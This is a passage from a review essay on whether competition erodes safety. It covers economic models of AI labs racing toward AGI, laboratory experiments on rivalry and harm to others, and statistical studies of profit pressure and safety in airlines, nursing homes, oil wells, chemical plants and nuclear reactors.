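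The critical number of firms also affects what happens when a government restricts computing power or other resources. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, and with many competitors they also raise the risk of catastrophe. But when there are few competitors, firms may put enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce that risk, so a restriction could raise it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different kind of model, from the theory of investment under uncertainty. It also finds conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", in which firms deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. It rejects the idea that fear of a shared catastrophe would restrain rival firms as it restrains nuclear powers. This is nearly the opposite of the stag-hunt argument. The two arguments seem to differ mostly on whether a firm can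 expect its rivals to stop if it does. If it can't, a larger catastrophe gives it little reason to stop, because stopping alone would hardly reduce the danger.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the difference between racing and acting together. In the model, three AI companies compete during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety and chooses how to divide the rest between serving customers and making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before the later stages, which are the most dangerous. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

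In the model, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's value at the end of the period. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive at the same time.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
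| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the share that is best for the three labs together | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| As above, but the rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

To explain the gap, Gan asked how large a reduction in risk a lab would demand before accepting one more month of delay. If the three labs decide together, they lose only the return on their money, set at 0.25 percent a month, because one of them wins the prize in any case. A lab deciding alone also loses some of its chance of the prize, worth another 2.5 percent, so it loses 2.75 percent in all. Because it counts only its own third of what a catastrophe would destroy, it demands a reduction in risk three times that loss, or about 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard (the monthly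 rates of catastrophe added up). This is 33 times what the labs would demand together.

Gan divided this figure into 0.25 points for the delay itself, 0.5 for the hazard that each lab imposes on the others, and 7.5 for the contest. This division understates the importance of that hazard. If each lab counted the whole loss, the contest would add only 2.5 points, so the other 5 of its 7.5 points come from the hazard and the contest combined.

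Gan dealt with this by removing the two causes in both orders and averaging the results. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the hazard that firms don't pay for is removed first, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the gap, so the contest accounts for 65 percent on average. That average falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, which makes the unpaid hazard the larger cause. Even then, racing is much riskier than the common rule, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe compared with about 4 percent.

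Gan stressed that these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of what real companies will do. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest by assuming that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then choosing the value that would make them do so. A powerful contest is therefore partly built into the model.

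The method also breaks down if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Labs' impatience and the risk they impose on others are then enough to push them past the assumed speed, even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the chance of catastrophe, though those estimates cover more than a race at full speed. The model's "common rule" is also best only for the labs. Gan left out harm to the public beyond the labs' own losses, which would favour a slower pace, and the public benefits of better AI, which would favour a faster one.

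### Why one firm's restraint achieves little

If one of Gan's three labs adopts the cautious pace alone, its rivals slow down somewhat, from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about 27 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Most of the drop comes from the restrained lab's own research, since the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent if the rivals hadn't reacted.

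The restrained lab finishes about four years after the others, and by Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Under a common rule, it would go just as slowly but keep its 33 percent chance, because only differences in arrival dates affect who wins. The rule would also remove the danger from the other two labs.

Economists disagree about how rivals would react to one firm's restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if one company can credibly commit to a slower, safer path, its competitors should slow down too, which could leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, a small step back by one lab makes the others slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and speed up if it is small. The model's baseline case falls exactly between the two, so a small step has no effect on the other labs. In Fudenberg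 and Koh's model, one firm that races forever gets as far ahead of safety as two would, however cautious its rival is.

In Gan's model, a promise by all the labs to slow down would not hold by itself, because each could gain by secretly speeding up. Rules that require more safety work but don't limit speed would also lose part of their effect. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, five times the baseline, racing labs would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set their speed. Gan therefore expected the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

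Publishing every discovery immediately would slow the labs as much as a common rule would, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would move all of them closer to the same danger. Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous concerns a different kind of openness, in which teams learn how strong their rivals are but don't share what they know. Gan acknowledged that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing would also inform foreign competitors.

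### When competition makes products safer

In some markets a firm can win customers by being safer than its rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers an AI provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer questions about bookings. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers or the agency pays the penalty. The agencies therefore have a reason to make the model safer, either by training it further themselves or by paying the provider to do it.

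The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Tsoy treated accidents as part of the cost of each sale. That cost falls as a firm collects more data for safety training, but each additional example helps less than the one before.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its competitors. If two equally large agencies offer nearly identical services, Tsoy's formula for profits implies that almost half of what one gains from a small reduction in accident costs comes out of the other's profits, so the industry gains only about half as much as the agency does. The agencies therefore tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, which is the reverse of what happens in a race to build AGI.

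The provider may still spend too little on safety, because its work helps all the agencies but it can recover only part of that benefit through fees. A legal minimum safety standard increases spending in this model, although a very strict one could reduce profits enough to drive the provider out of the market. Even if the agencies spend more than is best for the industry, they may still spend less than is best for society. Tsoy studied everyday errors such as bad advice and offensive language, and explicitly excluded catastrophic risks.

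The result depends on the agencies paying for their own accidents. If a chatbot's mistakes harmed only strangers who could not complain or sue, safety training would bring an agency no savings and no extra customers. Any agency that paid for it would have higher costs than its rivals, so competition would discourage safety spending instead of encouraging it.

Many accidents harm both customers and strangers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. Buyers want working brakes, which also protect pedestrians who had no part in the sale. But buyers' demand for safety protects others only if buyers can judge how safe a product is, and Askell and her co-authors thought that would be difficult with complex AI.

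In the AGI models, a catastrophe harms the company that causes it and its rivals equally. A lab that prevents one therefore gains no advantage over its competitors. By contrast, a travel agency that prevents bad advice protects mainly itself and its customers. Competition favours safety when an accident harms the supplier that caused it more than it harms other suppliers.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of whether insurers could help regulate advanced AI, makes a similar distinction. It argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it argues that companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, which does little to improve product quality today.

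### Which assumptions fit weapons makers

For weapons, the effect of rivalry on safety depends on the type of accident. A company whose drones sometimes attack the army that launched them is harming its own customer, much like a travel agency with a bad chatbot. Rivalry should improve this kind of safety if the army can trace the failures and switch to another supplier.

Neither group of models fits harm to civilians in another country well, because that harm threatens neither the customer nor the companies. Unless the army objects or a court awards damages, *L* is close to zero, and any delay for extra testing makes *q′* negative. A company in this position has even less reason to be careful than the labs in Gan's model, which could lose their own business in a catastrophe.

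A large war started by two countries' automated defences reacting to each other would be closer to a race for AGI, because it could ruin the makers of both systems along with everyone else. A company that spent money to prevent such a war would protect its competitors as much as itself. But Gan's figures of 18 and 69 months don't apply here, because they depend on assumptions about how AI speeds up AI research.

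The prize also differs from that of a single race for AGI. A drone company that delivers a year late may lose a contract, particularly during a war, but armies often keep several suppliers and place new orders. The competition is therefore more like a race without a finish line. Emery and colleagues' reasoning suggests this should make it less dangerous, because a small lead matters less. But a start-up that needs its first contract to survive could still act as if everything depended on winning it.

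The most important difference is that one buyer can set the same rule for every bidder. A defence ministry that wants six more months of trials can write them into the contract. No company then falls behind its rivals by testing, just as no lab in Gan's model loses its chance of the prize under a common rule. This works even if the companies don't trust each other, provided the ministry wants the trials enough to wait for them.

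A ministry may be unwilling to wait because it is racing other states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that countries may find it harder to accept safety measures that slow development if they believe others are not adopting comparable ones. Hostility also matters more between states than between companies. Armstrong and his co-authors left out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, but some governments at war might feel that way.

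The stag-hunt argument gives less reason to expect cooperation on autonomous weapons than on superhuman AI, because it relies on the chance that building the technology will itself cause a catastrophe. A state can build a nuclear weapon without using it, so the forum post treats the race to build such weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. In its example, each side loses 1 by building, and a side that builds alone takes 2 from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both sides lose 1 if both build. Most autonomous weapons are probably closer to this case, since adding one more drone to an arsenal is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, even two governments that trusted each other completely would have a reason to cheat, and a common rule would need inspections and penalties to hold.

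## Laboratory experiments on competition and harm to others

The race models assume that people will accept more danger if it helps them beat a rival. Experimenters can test this by paying participants to compete. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews earlier tournament experiments, in which people often took bigger risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the money. Fernández Domingos and Han then designed a game in which the risky move is also the faster one.

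### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han paired participants online and told each to act for a company competing with the other's for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. A Safe move earned 1 unit of money if the rival also played Safe and 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. An Unsafe move earned 2.4 units if the rival played Safe and 2 if the rival also played Unsafe. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

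Unsafe moves carried a risk for the player who made them. A winner who had always played Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance, depending on the version of the game, of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Playing Unsafe only half the time halved that chance. The experimenters recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and paid them £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

The table shows what players could expect to earn, in units, if they never changed their move. The last column gives the share of Unsafe moves that participants made after the first round.

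| Maximum risk of a setback | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe moves by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

At 10 percent, Unsafe was the better choice, even for the two players together. At 60 percent, a player choosing between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe was in a stag hunt. Always playing Safe was the best reply to a rival who did the same, but it earned only about 5 units against a rival who always played Unsafe. At 90 percent, two players who always played Unsafe could expect 14 pence each, compared with £1.18 each for two who always played Safe, yet participants played Unsafe more than half the time.

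Players could also cut safety just a little, because the smallest lead is enough to win, as in Armstrong's model. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe wins the whole prize, with a 7 percent risk of a setback. That player's expected earnings are about 103 units, far more than from always playing Safe or always playing Unsafe.

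Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent version later, and participants played Unsafe more often in that version. The size of the penalty therefore seems to matter when it is small, but raising an already large penalty had no detectable effect.

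The finding in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, being one step further behind went with about a third higher odds of playing Unsafe next, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimate was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to play Unsafe again. A simpler analysis with one overall effect of position also found slightly more Unsafe play among players who were ahead, although that could be chance. Players who prefer Unsafe moves get ahead by making them, so the effect of position is hard to separate from players' existing preferences.

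The rules may also explain part of the effect. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could play Unsafe for the extra money at no risk. A drone company that trails its competitors has no such protection, because its product can still fail.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the simpler analysis, participants had 2.4 times the odds of playing Unsafe if their rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, but Fernández Domingos and Han warned that it does not prove cause and effect, since each player's moves depend on the whole history of the game.

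The researchers concluded that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment gives limited support for that, because no participants played without a rival for comparison. The setbacks also harmed only the player who had taken the risk. Participants took large risks with their own winnings, but it remains unclear whether they would have taken more or fewer if other people's lives had been at stake.

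### The price of a mouse

Armin Falk and Nora Szech put a third party at risk in a 2013 experiment with 787 participants in Bonn. Some participants chose alone between receiving €10 and saving a laboratory mouse that would otherwise be gassed. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20. If they agreed, the mouse died; otherwise it lived and neither received anything. Breyer and Weimann (2014) report in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that 45.9 percent of people deciding alone would let the mouse die for €10 or less, compared with 72.2 percent in the two-person market. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76 percent, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*.

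In the experiment from which Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, most of the increase in people's willingness to cause harm for money came when a lone decision became a bargain between two people, where the seller had no competitor. Adding rivals raised the share of willing sellers by only about four points, although it also lowered the price at which they sold.

Breyer and Weimann argued that the individual choice in Falk and Szech's experiment was more like a market than the bargaining that Falk and Szech called a market. They regarded bargaining between two parties as untypical of markets. A supermarket shopper takes the price as given and decides alone whether to pay extra for fair-trade chocolate, much like the person who could give up €10 to save a mouse. For weapons, the bargaining version is arguably the better comparison, since a defence ministry negotiates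 with a handful of suppliers.

They also found that almost the same share of mice died when pairs bargained (47.7 percent) as when people decided alone (45.9 percent). Falk and Szech replied that a trade takes two willing people, so if morals had not changed, only 45.9 percent of 45.9 percent, or 21 percent, of the mice should have died. Breyer and Weimann pointed out that the correct benchmark is higher, because someone who wants €15 can still trade with someone who would accept €5. How much higher depends on how many such pairs the experiment contained.

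Their remaining objection was that the individual and bargaining conditions differed in too many ways. People deciding alone made one choice, while the bargainers played ten rounds, only one of which counted for payment, and shared responsibility with a partner.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of bargaining from that of repetition. They offered students in Zurich up to 20 Swiss francs to give up a 60-franc donation that would pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some bargained in pairs over the 20 francs and others decided alone, and within each group some played once and others ten times. Of the 666 participants, 62 only judged how most people would see the choice, and 61 of them expected others to call taking the money socially inappropriate.

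The three researchers reproduced Falk and Szech's main result when they compared, as Falk and Szech had, a single decision with a repeated market. When they compared all their groups, they attributed the effect to repetition and found no support for the claim that markets erode moral values. Falk and Szech's method of counting may have contributed to the effect, because they classified sellers by the lowest price they had accepted or asked for in any of the ten rounds. Someone with a 10 percent chance of giving in each round has a 65 percent chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds.

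A weapons company also faces the same temptation each time it decides whether to ship an update or run another trial. If repetition weakens people's restraint, a company without competitors would be at risk too, and reducing competition wouldn't help much.

### Buyers who pay to avoid harm

In the mouse experiment, the only way to avoid harm was to refuse to trade. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, let firms in a laboratory market choose between making a product cheaply, which harmed a third party, and paying more to make a version that reduced the harm. Consumers then chose what to buy.

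In the Swiss part of the study, many firms kept offering the less harmful product and many consumers kept paying extra for it. They generally continued to do so when the researchers changed the market conditions. In a later, similar experiment, Bartling, Valero and Weber found that raising consumers' incomes increased the market share of responsible products.

These results contradict a strong version of the underinvestment claim, in which firms always choose the cheapest product if someone else bears the harm. The buyers weren't protecting themselves, so the selfish demand for safety in the theory doesn't explain their behaviour. But a responsible firm in this market needs customers who will pay its higher price. A start-up selling drones to one army depends on the preferences of a few officials, whose budget limits how many drones they can buy. If the safer drone costs 20 percent more,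 they can buy five for the price of six ordinary ones, and they may think the sixth would have saved some of their own soldiers.

### Forty-five ways to ask the same question

A single experiment can mislead because its result depends on details of the design. To measure how much the design matters, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023) invited research teams to design their own online tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs, randomly selected 50, and ran the 45 for which the teams delivered working software. They randomly assigned 18,123 participants to these designs, about 400 to each, half with competition and half without.

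One team measured how much participants lied about the number of puzzles they had solved. Participants earned 10 pence for every puzzle they reported, and those in the competitive group got another 70 pence if they reported more than an opponent. In another experiment, the person in a group of 25 who positioned the most sliders correctly won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. A third team awarded symbolic medals for a coding task, then let participants add to or reduce other players' money at a small cost to themselves.

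On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. A randomly chosen competitor would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition made no difference. The gap between 45.9 and 72.2 percent in the mouse experiment converts to about 0.6 standard deviations, seven times as large.

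Results varied between designs more than chance can explain. Eight of the 45 designs showed a harmful effect that was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, two showed a significant beneficial effect, and the other 35 were inconclusive. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten.

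In economic theory, competition should do the most damage when bad behaviour helps people win, which could explain some of this variation. Bad behaviour helped people win in 26 of the 45 designs, but Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between those designs and the others. They cautioned that they had too few designs of each type to detect a modest difference.

The average may be a little too high. In four designs, the share of participants who quit differed between the two groups, and without those designs the effect shrinks to about 0.063. Evidence of harm was also weaker in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly. However, the project avoided selective reporting, a common source of bias in published research, by registering its plan beforehand and reporting every design it ran. The average is better evidence about competition in general than the mouse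 experiment, and it suggests that rivalry alone makes a typical person only slightly less moral.

### From participants to companies

Random assignment rules out the possibility that ruthless people simply choose competitive jobs, but it can't show that a board would respond to rivalry as its members would individually. In *Social responsibility in market interaction*, Irlenbusch and Saxler list shared responsibility among the market features that may weaken people's concern for outsiders. An engineer at a drone company may propose a test, a manager may postpone it, and a procurement officer may accept the drone without it, and each can reasonably think someone else is responsible. Unlike a participant alone at a computer, companies also have safety officers and lawyers whose job is to object.

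Someone who wouldn't lie for 70 pence might lie to save a $50m contract, but they would also risk their career if caught. Nobody has run a controlled experiment with stakes that large, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

The harm is also less visible in a company than in these experiments. Falk and Szech showed participants a video of mice dying, and almost all participants in the Zurich experiment recognised that taking the money would look wrong. An engineer who skips a trial adds a small probability of harm to people she will never see. She may also believe that an earlier delivery will save lives on her own side, so she may not feel that she is making a moral choice.

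Finally, competition can shift business to careless companies without making any company less careful. Suppose ten companies bid for drone contracts, two of them skimp on testing, and the army can't tell which. If those two deliver sooner and win most of the orders, most of the drones in service will come from careless companies. Experimenters who assign a fixed group of people to compete or not would miss this effect.

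## Statistical studies of profit pressure and safety in other industries

Economists who study whole industries can observe business moving from careful companies to careless ones, with real money at stake. But companies do not get their debts, owners or rivals at random, which makes it hard to tell whether financial pressure causes poor safety. Bad management, for example, may cause both a company's losses and its workers' injuries. The more convincing studies therefore use an event that changed the pressure on some companies but not on similar ones, such as a court ruling that changed the law in only part of the country. Researchers then compare the change in safety between the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences.

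These studies can show whether more profit pressure makes companies more or less safe, but seldom whether the companies were spending too little on safety to begin with.

### Companies short of money

Airlines are useful for studying how poor profits affect safety because crashes are hard to conceal. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986 and related each year's accidents to the previous year's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs). She used the previous year's margin because a crash can itself reduce profits in the year it happens. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or about 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

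That estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because better-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

The link was strongest among smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at large ones. For 1981 to 1986, she also had data on incidents, which are hazardous events that fall short of an accident and are about thirty times as common. A profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents at small airlines, but about 1 percent more at large ones. Airlines have some discretion over what they report as an incident, so a high count can also reflect conscientious reporting. Rose suggested that large airlines may differ because they can raise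 money more easily, or because federal inspectors give them less opportunity to skimp on safety.

A later study by Madsen, covering 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, agrees with the earlier one about prosperous airlines but not about failing ones. It found that airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU's summary. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that an airline's profits were above or below its goal. Managers just short of a target may be the most tempted to trade safety for small savings, although Madsen doubted that anyone does so consciously.

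Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied a much wider range of companies by matching the injury logs that US employers have to keep with the parent companies' accounts for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the following year, and 6.5 percent more of the injuries that made a worker miss at least a day. Future debt did not predict injuries, so the injuries probably weren't causing the debt. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but that link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time. They described this first set of results as "far from conclusive".

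They then examined three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons that had little to do with safety: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the price of oil. A company's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others, so the events serve as three separate tests. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. Some hidden difference between companies could still explain the result, but only if it biased all three tests in the same direction.

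*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examined companies that broke the terms of a loan, which gives lenders power over how a company is run. It found that the resulting pressure to cut costs made work more dangerous for ordinary employees. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe instead found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw replied that the sample was small and that violations recorded by inspectors are a poor measure of injuries, since a company can save money in ways that raise the risk without breaking a rule.

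Cohn and Wardlaw's evidence supports the underinvestment claim less directly than it seems to. They also found that companies were worth 6.1 percent less for each additional standard deviation in their injury rate, so the injuries appear to have cost the owners money. If so, some of these companies skipped safety measures that would have paid for themselves, because they couldn't spare the cash that year. More profit would help with that problem but not with an externality, a harm whose cost falls on others, because a rich company has the same reason to ignore it as a poor one.

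Researchers can use metal mines to separate the effect of a cash shortage from that of the incentive to profit. When the world price of a metal rises, a mine earns more, but it also loses more each time it stops work to repair a machine or train its staff. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that price rises substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules at US mines, while events that only gave the mines more cash reduced injuries. A drone company in wartime is more like a mine during a price boom than a struggling airline, since it has money and more orders than it can fill.

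### New owners in nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and usually have a strong incentive to raise profits within a few years. They bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 for-profit nursing homes that operated in the United States between 2000 and 2017. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened to patients after a purchase, using the records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the government's insurance for older people.

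After private equity firms bought nursing homes, the share of patients who died during their stay or in the following 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 percent, relative to other homes. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients after the purchase, which would partly hide any harm. To correct for this, Gupta and his co-authors used the distance between patients and nursing homes to predict who would go where. Patients tend to choose a nursing home near where they live, and living close to one owned by private equity has no visible connection with how ill a person is. With this method, the researchers estimated that private equity homes raised deaths by 11 percent.

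Nursing assistants, who wash patients and help them move around, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient after the purchase. The homes did hire more registered nurses where patients were at high risk, and the extra deaths came mostly from patients at lower risk. The homes' reported net income didn't change, but their interest payments more than tripled.

An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated a 10 percent rise in deaths, or 20,150 lives lost over twelve years. Without the correction for healthier patients, that total would be only about a fifth as large. The correction also doesn't account for how buyers chose nursing homes, and the ones they bought were larger and more often in cities than other homes. An older study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence of worse care, though it didn't examine deaths. On balance, the study of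 4.2 million patients is stronger evidence, and it measures deaths, which a nursing home can't easily disguise.

### Companies that can leave the bill behind

In theory, a company with few assets takes too little care because no court can make it pay for a large accident. A change in Texas's rules for oil and gas drillers provided a test of this theory. Drillers need to plug a well at the end of its life so that it doesn't leak, which typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small driller could avoid the bill by going out of business and leaving an "orphan" well for someone else to deal with.

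Under a 2001 law, Texas made every driller buy a bond, a form of insurance that covers damage the driller can't afford to pay for. Insurers charged more to drillers with weak finances or a poor environmental record. From March 2002, each company had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, and companies couldn't choose their renewal month. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared the industry before and after the requirement took effect.

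In the first year, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of companies left the industry, compared with 10 to 17 percent in each of the previous four years. About 7 percent of the largest fifth left, the same as the year before. The number of orphan wells left by companies that closed fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Boomhower also estimated that violations of the state's rules fell by about 23 percent. Oil and gas production fell by around 5 percent among small companies that stayed.

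The rule applied to every driller in the state within a year, so another change around 2002 could have contributed to the improvement. But the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) points out that large companies sold at the same prices and their violations of water-protection rules hardly changed, which counts against that explanation. Part of the improvement came from the worst companies leaving. Most of their production passed to larger companies with better records, so the bond reversed the process in which careless suppliers take business from careful ones.

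Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the other direction. A US law known as Superfund lets the Environmental Protection Agency make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43m each. If a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts in some regions used to hold the parent company liable whenever it had control over the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that the parent was liable only if it had run the polluting plant itself. Courts in other regions already followed a narrow rule, so plants there could serve as a comparison. Many parents owned plants in both kinds of region.

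Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They cut pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production by 15 to 17 percent, while their output and number of employees stayed about the same. The increase in waste came mostly from subsidiaries with weak finances, as the judgment-proof theory predicts. Investors seem to have understood the ruling's value, because shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1 percent around the time of the oral arguments.

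Akey and Appel measured pounds of chemicals, as reported by the plants themselves, rather than damage to health. They also acknowledged that several studies of other industries had found no sign that companies take bigger risks when close to bankruptcy. Still, one study followed a rule that made companies pay more, and the other followed a ruling that let them pay less. Both found that most of the response came from companies that couldn't have covered the full bill. It is hard to think of an unrelated cause that would produce both results.

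Newer work suggests that companies sometimes arrange to be judgment-proof. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that US oil and gas companies often sell wells that earn little, and that such wells are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenues. After a sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. Companies may also sell old wells because a small company with low costs can keep them running for longer, but if that were the main reason, one would expect the wells to produce more after a sale than they otherwise would have.

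In the chemical industry, each extra layer of companies within a corporate group was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is weaker evidence, because groups may place their dirtiest plants furthest from the parent company. In that case the layers wouldn't add to total pollution, but this placement would still suggest that the parent wanted some distance from the liability.

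### Competing for customers

Drivers usually want their cars to pass emissions tests, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. Bennett and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 US garages. Garages with more competitors nearby were considerably more likely to pass a car, and more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The study had no direct proof of cheating in individual tests, and areas with many garages may differ in other ways. But one would expect this result when customers value leniency and can easily go elsewhere.

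Competition had the opposite effect in some nursing homes. Gupta and colleagues report that Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found private equity owners made more nurses available where a home had many competitors and fewer where it had little competition. This may be because patients' families can see whether a nurse is there.

Airline safety doesn't seem to have suffered after the United States let airlines compete freely on price in 1978. Rose tested whether average accident risk rose in later years and found no increase. Airlines rarely compete openly on safety, which Savage attributes to market failures that leave mainstream airlines offering similar levels of safety. Most passengers have no way to compare airlines' maintenance, although they can easily compare fares.

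These studies isolate the effect of competition less cleanly than the Texas bond isolates the effect of liability, because towns with many garages or nursing homes weren't chosen at random. Their results still fit the theory that competition makes companies pay closer attention to what customers want and can see, such as a nurse in a nursing home or an undeserved certificate from a garage.

### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

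About half of the commercial nuclear reactors in the United States were sold after the restructuring of electricity markets began in the late 1990s. Utilities whose prices were set by regulators sold them to independent companies that sold power on the open market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety. Others expected them to manage the reactors better, because a shutdown would cost them a great deal.

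Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared nuclear reactors that were sold with those that weren't. Safety improved after the sales, with fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for employees. The reactors also produced more electricity. In a summary published by LSE (2014), Hausman warned that the individual estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare.

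Five years later, Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns. After they corrected what they saw as errors in the original data and methods, the improvement was much smaller, and it lost statistical significance when they left out 2008 and 2009. They did not reexamine fires or radiation exposure, and their results don't show that the sales made anything worse. The best reading is probably that a stronger profit motive did no visible harm to reactor safety, but the evidence that it helped is fragile.

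The new owners also remained under the same federal safety regulator as the old ones, and its scrutiny seems to improve safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors that went through a 10 percent longer review before receiving an operating licence later had about 4 percent fewer reportable safety events a month. The study controlled for many differences between reactors, but the length of reviews wasn't random. If the regulator spent longer on the designs that worried it most, the true benefit of a longer review would be larger than this figure.

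### When profit and safety align

An accident costs a company its own losses, such as a wrecked machine or lost production, plus whatever other people make it pay. Where its own losses would be large, a company that pursues profit harder should guard against accidents more carefully. A nuclear plant is a good example, because it is expensive to build and earns nothing while it is shut.

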